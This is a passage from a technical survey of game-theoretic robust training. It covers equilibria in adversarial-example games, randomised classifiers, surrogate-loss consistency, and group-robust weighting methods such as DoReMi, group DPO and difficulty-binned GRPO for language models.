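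If the loss is also upper semicontinuous in the input, the opponent has an optimal attack that sends each example to a single point. For zero-one error, upper semicontinuity means that a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the set of perturbed distributions is convex and compact, and that the risk is linear in the distribution. The opponent's side therefore satisfies the conditions of the minimax theorem, so any duality gap must come from the learner's side.

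### Two classifiers and a coin

Suppose the learner has two classifiers, both correct on a certain input. The opponent can move that input left, which fools only f₁, or right, which fools only f₂. The errors are:

| | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 |

As in the example of the offensive comment, the learner has an error of 1 if it commits to one classifier, and lowers this to 1/2 if it chooses between two with a fair coin that the opponent can't see. If the opponent moves first, it has to randomize too, because the learner could otherwise pick the classifier that withstands its move. The Wasserstein ball already allows this, since the opponent can move half of the probability at a point to the left and half to the right.

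Meunier and colleagues turn this into a small classification problem. Half the examples have label −1 and lie at x = 0. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The opponent can move each example by at most 1. Classifier f₁ answers +1 below −1/2, and f₂ answers +1 above 1/2. Each has an ordinary error of 1/4 and a robust error of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the robust error to 3/4, because an attack on a negative example then works only half the time.

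But a classifier that always answers −1 does better than the coin, with a robust error of 1/2. No classifier can improve on that, because the opponent can move every positive example to 0, where the two labels are then equally common. So the learner needs a coin in this problem only because its class of classifiers is so small.

### What randomising guarantees

Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if the learner may randomise over its class and the loss is non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The class can be any set of neural networks with continuous activations. The opponent always has an optimal distribution, and the learner can get as close to the value of the game as it likes. The learner can attain the value itself if the class is finite, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. Zero-one error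 is generally not lower semicontinuous in the parameters, because it can jump up when a score reaches zero. For networks with continuous parameters, the theorem therefore guarantees only approximate saddle points under zero-one error. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a regularised version of the game.

The learner does not need a saddle point if it has a best first move. That move and the opponent's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that its version of the Wasserstein game has such an equilibrium under continuity assumptions that neural networks satisfy. To prove that the game has a saddle point without randomisation, the paper also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters.

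How much does a coin help? *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) answers this for two classifiers with robust errors η₁ and η₂. Let c be the share of examples on which the opponent can fool either classifier but never both with the same perturbation. Mixing beats the better classifier exactly when c > |η₁ − η₂|, and a fair coin then gives a robust error of

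(η₁ + η₂ − c)/2.

If both errors are 40% and c is 20%, the coin lowers the error to 30%. Since c can't exceed either error, mixing can at most halve the larger error.

A learner who needs the same answer every time can draw the random numbers in advance and take a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that the number of draws only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations. As with groups, the vote can fail when half of the draws are wrong, and in the two-by-two game its error is still 1.

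### Any classifier allowed

Pydi and Jog let the learner choose any decision region instead of a network's parameters. For two classes and zero-one error, they prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a saddle point in which neither player randomises. Their theorem covers Euclidean space and more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) builds on this theorem and describes the assumption that the data have densities as a main limitation of its own results.

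The midpoint matters because no classifier can be right there for two differently labelled examples that can both reach it. If the classes are equally common, the smallest robust error is

½ · (1 − D),

where D is the share of one class that remains unpaired when we match as many examples as possible with examples of the other class within 2ε. D is an optimal-transport cost, equal to 0 for every short move and 1 for every long one. Pydi and Jog extend the formula to classes of unequal size.

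Suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and class B from 6 to 16, with ε = 1. Each A between 4 and 10 can pair with the B two units to its right, so D is 0.4 and the smallest robust error is 30%. A threshold at 8 achieves this. It fails on every A above 7 and every B below 9, which is 30% of each class, although its ordinary error is only 20%. At the saddle point, the opponent shifts every A one unit to the right and every B one unit to the left. The classes then overlap from 5 to 11, and every rule errs on half the examples there.

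The formula gives a lower bound for every network, however large. This bound can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. On a finite sample, the bound tends to be too low, because the best classifier for the sample can exploit gaps between examples that more data would fill.

With more than two classes, randomising can help even if every classifier is allowed. Suppose three examples from different classes form a triangle with sides of length 1, and ε is 0.55. The adversary can move any two examples to a common point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier gives only one label at each common point, so at most one example is safe and the robust error is at least 2/3. A learner who picks between the two labels at each common point with equal probability classifies each example correctly half the time, which lowers the robust error to 1/2. With two classes, no three examples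 can all conflict like this.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes the lower bound for several classes with a linear program. If an attacker can perturb a set of examples from different classes to the same point, their guaranteed probabilities of a correct answer add up to at most one. Combining bounds for pairs of classes gives a very loose result, but leaving out the largest sets of conflicting examples gives a result close to the optimum with much less computation. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) describes a related approach by García Trillos and colleagues, who rewrite adversarial learning as an optimal-transport problem between several distributions at once.

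### When attacks have a cost

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that no pure equilibrium exists in a game that penalises the opponent for attacking. The penalty helps explain the apparent contradiction with Pydi and Jog. The opponent's payoff is the error minus λ times either the share of examples it moves or the average distance it moves them, with λ between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that the classifier is the sign of a continuous function and that either label can occur at any input. Without the penalty, they note, a "trivial" equilibrium can exist, in which the opponent pushes every example towards the boundary. The threshold example has an equilibrium of this kind.

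If the opponent in that example incurs a penalty for each point it moves, it moves only the points that can cross the threshold. It moves every A between 7 and 8 up across the threshold and every B between 8 and 9 down across it, so all points between 7 and 8 are now from class B and all those between 8 and 9 are from class A. A learner who swaps the two labels there lowers the error from 30% to 10%, but then the opponent attacks differently. Pinot and colleagues prove that this always happens, because the learner can infer which labels to change from any attack that is worth its penalty.

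They also prove that for every deterministic classifier h₁, some random mixture has a lower penalised risk when the opponent incurs a penalty λ for each example it moves. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. Because α must exceed 1 − λ, an attack that fools only h₂ gains less than the penalty, so the opponent doesn't make it. The weight that the theorem allows on h₂ falls to zero as λ does, so the theorem gives no reason to randomise against an opponent who faces no penalty.

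In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a mixture of two networks classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. Both figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. Meunier and colleagues, who used different networks and attacks, reported gains of just over one percentage point and said their experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

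### Surrogate losses and scores near zero

Frank and Niles-Weed prove similar duality results for surrogate losses. Under perturbation, the score at one input affects every example within ε of it, so we can no longer find the best scores one input at a time. Frank and Niles-Weed consider two classes and a loss φ(s), where s is the score for the true label. They assume that φ is non-negative, lower semicontinuous, never increases with s, and tends to zero as s grows. If scores may be any function of the input, including infinite values, then

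- the duality gap is zero,
- both players have an optimal choice,
- each optimal choice is a best response to the other.

An optimal attack is therefore a strongest possible attack against every classifier that minimises the robust surrogate risk. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this explains why the same perturbation often fools several networks, since the attack depends on the data rather than on one model. Pinot and colleagues conclude the opposite, that an attack designed to work on all classifiers is never optimal against any of them. The results differ because Pinot and colleagues' game penalises the attacker for perturbing inputs. Neither theorem applies exactly to real networks, because training searches a limited class of classifiers and may not find the best one in it.

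These results don't guarantee that a small surrogate risk leads to a small robust error. A surrogate is consistent if every sequence of classifiers that approaches the smallest surrogate risk also approaches the smallest error. Cross-entropy is consistent for ordinary error but not always for robust error.

Meunier and colleagues' example shows why. Dividing the score of f₁, which is −x − 1/2, by 100 leaves its labels unchanged, so the robust error is still 100%. But all scores within the opponent's reach are then close to zero, and the robust cross-entropy is 0.698. The smallest possible value is 0.693, because the opponent can always move the positive examples to 0, where no score gives a lower loss than even odds. Dividing by larger numbers brings the loss as close to 0.693 as we like, but the error stays at 100%, even though 50% is achievable.

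Tiny scores are harmless in ordinary classification, because where both labels are equally likely, either answer is wrong half the time. Under perturbation the signs of neighbouring scores must also agree, since a change of sign within reach lets the opponent fool both classes. A convex loss hardly penalises that change when the scores are small. Where the labels are equally likely, its average is lowest at a score of zero, so the learner has no reason to commit to a label. A loss can avoid this by giving commitment a lower average loss than a score of zero. For example, take a loss that equals 1 for scores up to 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a score of 1. With equally likely labels, its average is 1 at a score of zero but only 1/2 at a score of 1 or −1. But such a loss is not convex, and like the zero-one error it is flat for misclassified examples. *The Adversarial Consistency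 of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) analyses which surrogates are consistent by comparing how they and the robust error approach their minima.

Convex surrogates are consistent on some distributions, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links this to whether the most robust classifier is unique. Roughly, uniqueness means that where two optimal classifiers disagree, we can choose the labels freely without raising the robust error. It fails in the example above, where always answering −1 and always answering +1 are both optimal but f₁, which uses both answers, is not. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives an equivalent condition, that under some optimal attack the two classes are almost never equally likely. Two bell curves of the same width satisfy it if their means are more than 2ε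 apart, because after the opponent shifts each by ε towards the other, their heights are equal at only one point.

### Different objectives for the two players

Maximising a surrogate loss can also lead the opponent to choose the wrong perturbation. Suppose there are three labels and two possible perturbations. Under the first, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30, so its prediction is right, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. Under the second, it gives the true label 0.45 and one of the others 0.55, so its prediction is wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. An opponent who maximises cross-entropy picks the first, although only the second causes an error.

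In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) therefore give the players different objectives. The opponent tries to cause classification errors, while the learner minimises a surrogate loss on the perturbed examples. They report that this method produces models about as robust as standard adversarial training does, and that it avoids robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, also reports competitive results on CIFAR-10.

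If the opponent finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy, that maximum, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the robust error. Robey and colleagues' claim that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness is therefore too strong in this case. In practice, the opponent finds only an approximate maximum, which gives no such bound.

In the new formulation, the two players no longer have opposite payoffs, so the duality theorems don't apply directly. With two labels and a strictly decreasing loss, the new formulation makes no difference, because the perturbation with the highest loss is also the one most likely to cause an error. The problem with scores near zero therefore remains in this case.

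### Alternating training can go in circles

Training may never reach a saddle point, even when one exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), by Balcan and colleagues, studies a linear game in which the players take turns best-responding to each other's latest move. Every saddle point of this game has the same robust classifier, but the alternating moves may never converge to it.

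The trouble comes from features whose sign the opponent can reverse. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, the only feature is x = 0.5y, and the opponent can move x by 1. The classifier's score is wx, with w between −1 and 1.

1. If w = 1, the opponent changes the feature to −0.5y, which points to the wrong label.
2. The learner's best response is w = −1.
3. The opponent then changes the feature to 1.5y.
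4. The learner returns to w = 1, and the cycle starts again.

The robust choice is w = 0, which ignores the feature. The learner can find it by substituting the opponent's best response into the objective. The worst-case score for the true label is then 0.5w − |w|, which is highest at w = 0. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. The method needs a formula for the worst perturbation, which is available for linear models but not for deep networks in general.

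The cycle also depends on full best responses. If the learner instead takes small gradient steps, w moves towards zero from either side and stays close to it. Networks usually train in small steps, so this simple cycle may be rare in practice. However, Balcan and colleagues also report experiments in which standard adversarial training failed to converge.

### Can a fixed dataset replace the opponent?

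With finitely many groups, every local minimum of the largest risk is a stationary point of ordinary risk under some mixture. Perturbations give infinitely many distributions, and Słowik and Bottou's Theorem 2 extends the result to this case. It has two main assumptions:

- The family of distributions is tight. For any small probability δ, some bounded region contains at least 1 − δ of every distribution in the family.
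- The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is bounded and continuous, and its rate of change in the parameters is limited.

If θ\* is a local minimum of the robust risk, then the gradient of the ordinary risk at θ\* is zero under some distribution that is either a mixture from the family or a limit of such mixtures.

The first part of the proof is the same as for finitely many groups and gives a sequence of mixtures whose gradients shrink to zero. The mixtures might spread out forever without approaching any distribution, but tightness rules this out. Distributions over images are always tight because pixel values are bounded. The limit is also a legitimate attack because the set of perturbed distributions is convex and compact.

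So in principle there is a fixed augmented dataset of perturbed training examples on which the robust model is a stationary point of ordinary training. In the linear example, one such dataset changes the feature to −0.5y in three quarters of the copies and to 1.5y in the rest. The feature is then uncorrelated with the label, and minimising cross-entropy gives w = 0. Another such dataset sets every feature to 0, but then every value of w has the same loss. Training only on copies with −0.5y would lead to w = −1, which misclassifies examples perturbed to 1.5y.

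Finding the right dataset generally requires knowing the robust model, and the dataset changes with the model class and the budget. As with groups, a model can also be optimal on the right dataset without being robust. In the two-by-two game, the opponent's optimal dataset moves half of the copies left and half right, and f₁ and f₂ do equally well on it. For non-convex losses, the stationary point might not be a minimum of the ordinary risk, as in the tanh example.

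Słowik and Bottou are more concerned about the choice of permitted perturbations. If the set is too small, the model may still fail on changes outside it that people can't see. If it is too large, some changes make the image harder for people too, and these can dominate the worst case. The learner then needs calibration constants to allow for the extra difficulty. For groups, one can find these constants by training a separate model for each group, but there are far too many perturbations to do the same for them.

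## Robust weightings in language-model training

A language model's training text usually comes from a short list of sources, such as web pages, books and code, which can serve as the groups in the game. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It typically sees most of the text only once, and no model can predict text with certainty, so the training loss stays above zero and the group weights continue to affect training.

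### DoReMi

Developers must decide how much text to take from each source, or domain. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses two small models to choose these proportions for a large one. On The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, the method works as follows.

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size against an opponent who weights the domains. At each step, subtract the reference's loss from the proxy's loss on every token, replace negative differences with zero, and average within each domain. The opponent applies the exponential-weights update to these averages and mixes in 0.1% of the uniform weighting. The proxy then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.
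3. Average the weights over all steps.
4. Train a model with 8 billion parameters on text sampled in these proportions.

Training the two small models adds 8% to the computation. The share of one web collection, Pile-CC, rose from 11% to 61%, and that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. On five tasks, the large model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for the baseline, and its own final accuracy was 6.5 points higher. The table gives log-perplexity, the average loss per token.

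| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, default weights | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8B, weights from 280M proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 8B, weights from 1B proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B, default weights | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1B, weights from 1B proxy | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 1B proxy itself | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

The weights improved results on all 22 domains and helped the worst domain about as much as the average. An improvement on every domain can't come from resolving a conflict between them, because if the baseline had minimised its own weighted risk, no model of the same size could have beaten it on all of them. The new weights must have made training more efficient, which is valuable but different from robustness. The proxy, the model that the game should make robust, did worse than the baseline on every domain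 at 1B parameters. Xie and colleagues suspect that reweighting the loss works less well than resampling the text.

### How much of DoReMi is regret

The proxy's objective has the same form as the averaged regrets in MRO, but every domain's baseline is the risk of a single reference model trained on all the domains. If the reference minimises the risk under its own training proportions, then the reference and those proportions form a saddle point, even for non-convex networks. Playing the game therefore can't improve on the reference.

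In the coin example, a reference trained with 90% of its examples from the constant group predicts 0.14. Solving the game against this reference's risks gives f = 0.14 and a weight of 0.1 on the coin group, whereas MRO gives f = 0.3 and a weight of 0.5. An exact solver could therefore return the default weights, so DoReMi's new weights must come from imperfect training or from the method's heuristics.

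One heuristic Xie and colleagues use is to clip each token's loss difference at zero, because the opponent's update requires non-negative losses. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average difference is 0, but the clipped average is 0.25. Domains can therefore gain weight because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if the proxy is no worse on average. The proxy still minimises the unclipped loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

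Averaging the weights is standard in repeated play, but here the average includes the early steps, when an untrained proxy is compared with a fully trained reference. Xie and colleagues found that the weights vary most at the start. The weights probably reflect how quickly the proxy learns each domain as well as how hard the domain is.

Transferring the weighting to a larger model is also a heuristic, since the larger model's best responses may differ from the proxy's. The 1B proxy raised the share of OpenWebText most, while the 280M proxy raised that of Pile-CC most.

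### Comparisons with tuned mixtures

Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with a tuned mixture only on GLaM, a dataset with eight domains whose weights earlier developers had tuned on downstream tasks. After one round, DoReMi's average accuracy on those tasks was about the same as with uniform weights. After a second round, using a reference model trained with the first round's weights, it roughly matched the tuned mixture's average accuracy.

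In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested several mixing methods on models with 160 million parameters. For their grid search, they trained ten models on different fixed mixtures and kept the one with the lowest average validation loss. The table shows the average test perplexity for equal shares, and the difference from that figure for the other two methods (negative is better).

| Domains | Equal shares | Grid search | DoReMi |
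|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | −0.41 | +5.30 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.65 | −0.22 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +0.30 | +6.90 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.49 | +0.70 |

DoReMi beat equal shares in three of six settings and grid search in one, but it used only two extra training runs, while grid search used ten. When each method's search was limited to half a run, DoReMi beat grid search in four settings.

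Chen and colleagues attribute DoReMi's failures to its implicit assumption that training on one domain lowers the loss on that domain alone. Their method estimates the effects between domains during training and beat equal shares in all six settings, by 0.27 on average. However, it minimises average loss and has no opponent. The table doesn't show how DoReMi affected the worst domain, because it reports only averages. The reference model in these experiments was trained on equal shares, so equal shares would be a solution of the exact game. That DoReMi did much worse than equal shares therefore points to its approximations.

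*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that DoReMi's weights can also oscillate a lot when each domain's loss comes from a single pass over the text. As a result, the search may need a large part of the corpus before the mixture settles.

### Annotators who disagree

After pretraining, developers often train a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons.

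Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B and the other 20% prefer B. A single reward model predicts that A wins with probability 0.8, which gives the majority a cross-entropy of 0.22 and the minority 1.61. Minimising the worst group's loss moves the prediction to 0.5 and both losses to 0.69. The minority's loss falls, but the model no longer favours either response.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies group DRO to the DPO loss. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), the method also gives the language model each group's label. A flexible model can then recommend A to one group and B to the other, so the groups compete only where data or capacity is limited. Because protecting the worst group can harm the average, the 2024 paper also offers a compromise:

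(1 − χ) · [μ₁L₁ + … + μₘLₘ] + χ · max(L₁, …, Lₘ),

where Lᵢ is the DPO loss on group i and the μᵢ are fixed weights. This is group DRO with an opponent who controls only a share χ of the weight. With two groups, equal μᵢ and χ = 0.5, each group's weight stays between 0.25 and 0.75.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward model when preferences are diverse. They instead fit several reward models with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which model explains which choices and refitting the models. They then train the language model to maximise the smallest expected reward. They report that this method works on GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B when preferences differ. *MPO* (2025) objects that the competing objectives make training unstable and that combining several reward models with reinforcement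 learning requires a lot of computation.

A max-min over rewards also needs a common zero point, which comparisons don't provide. The usual reward model predicts choices from differences in reward, so adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change the predictions, but it can change the robust solution. Suppose group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, group 2 has the opposite values, and the language model gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The groups' expected rewards are p and 1 − p, and the max-min solution is p = 0.5. If we add 1 to all of group 2's rewards, the expected rewards become p and 2 − p, and the solution is p = 1.

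Regret cancels any constant added to a group's rewards, because the group's best achievable reward shifts by the same amount. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* has a similar aim, since it compares each group's welfare with that of the best fixed lottery over responses for that group.

Neither game protects against every change in the annotators. *TPO* (2026) adds uncertainty about the prompts and preferences within each group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) avoids group labels by inferring the mix of preferences from the comparisons, but aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. To judge whether the weights are worth learning, we would want to compare them with a fixed weighting tuned for the worst group.

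### Groups defined by difficulty

Reinforcement learning also trains models on problems with checkable answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

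Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, set up a game over the difficulty of the prompts. Each time the model attempts a prompt, they record whether at least one of its eight responses is correct. They average this over the prompt's recent attempts and use the average to place the prompt in one of ten bins, from bin 0 (below 10%) to bin 9 (90% or more). Prompts change bins as the model improves, but only when their average crosses a boundary by some margin.

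For each bin b, the opponent keeps a moving average of the GRPO loss and turns it into a weight:

S_b ← 0.88 · S_b + 0.12 · (mean loss in bin b),
weight = exp(0.65 · S_b), capped at 15.

It also corrects for each bin's share of the batch so that rare bins can receive large weights. The learner multiplies each prompt's advantages by the weight of its bin.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each run's best checkpoint answered correctly in at least one of eight responses.

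| Model size | Uniform GRPO | Learned prompt weights | Learned response budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In the last column, the prompts keep their usual weights, and a second algorithm gives each bin between 2 and 12 responses per prompt, with an average of 4. In theory, the gradient is least noisy when each bin's number of responses is proportional to the square root of its variance. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, that means 2 and 6 responses. This method gained about as much as the prompt weights, which suggests that more informative gradients may explain much of the improvement.

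These results are averages over test problems, and the only baseline is uniform GRPO. Panaganti and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy only in a small study on the MATH benchmark, where it was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with their method. Neither comparison included a tuned fixed mixture.

The difficulty bins are poorly suited to measuring robustness. By definition, the model solves any prompts in bin 0 less than 10% of the time, however much it has improved elsewhere. The opponent also put much of its weight on bins 6 to 8, whose prompts the model usually solves within eight attempts, rather than concentrating on bin 0. (Several captions in the paper call the high bins the hardest, which contradicts its definition.) This weighting may be good for learning, since a prompt with no correct responses has zero advantages and contributes nothing to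 learning, but it doesn't protect the worst group.

### A convex theorem and a neural policy

Panaganti and colleagues prove a version of the earlier guarantee for repeated play. It requires fixed groups and convex losses, and it applies only to the average of the parameters over all rounds. But the system they train has moving bins and a non-convex network, and their results come from its best checkpoint. They say that the theorem is an idealisation and doesn't guarantee convergence for such networks. When only the sampled bins give feedback, they rely on the method of Soma and colleagues, whose proof covers only an opponent fixed in advance.

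The opponent's update also differs from the one in the theorem, where losses accumulate over the rounds and the weights can therefore concentrate on the worst group. In this method the weights depend on a moving average, so if the scores lie between 0 and 1, no bin can have more than e^0.65 ≈ 1.9 times the weight of another. Panaganti and colleagues show that their smoothed objective exceeds the worst group's loss by at most ln(10)/0.65 ≈ 3.5, which is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1. Correcting for bin shares can produce larger scores, but then the weights partly measure how rare each bin is.

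The GRPO loss is a doubtful measure of a prompt's difficulty. Advantages average zero within each prompt, so until an update changes the model, the loss is zero for every prompt, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the related point that the loss can be zero both when all responses are right and when all are wrong, so their opponent uses the reward instead.

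### Tasks as groups

Ramesh and colleagues treat each type of task as a group. Their first experiment used an arithmetic game called Countdown, logic puzzles called Zebra puzzles, and ARC, where the model has to infer a rule from examples. With a strict worst-task objective, nearly all the weight went to the task that was currently worst and jumped to another when that one became the worst. Countdown got almost none. To prevent this, they raise the weight of tasks that have a low reward or are improving slowly. A parameter λ sets the importance of reward relative to improvement.

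If 80% of one task's prompts and 20% of another's have zero advantages, equal sampling gives the second task four times as many useful prompts. The method also corrects this imbalance by drawing extra prompts until the useful ones match the intended weights.

With a 3B model and three difficulty levels per task, setting λ = 1.2 raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and by 6 over DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards prompts with zero advantages. Larger values of λ helped the worst task but lowered average accuracy. With a 7B model trained on a mixture of mathematics, science questions and ARC, accuracy on the worst task was 12.6 points higher than with DAPO.

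This is the clearest evidence among these methods that learned weights can help the worst group. However, the main baselines sample tasks uniformly, favour tasks with large advantages, or train on one task family at a time. A fixed mixture tuned for the worst task might achieve part of the gain. The method also depends on reliable rewards, and *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that outliers tend to dominate the worst case when the signal is noisy.
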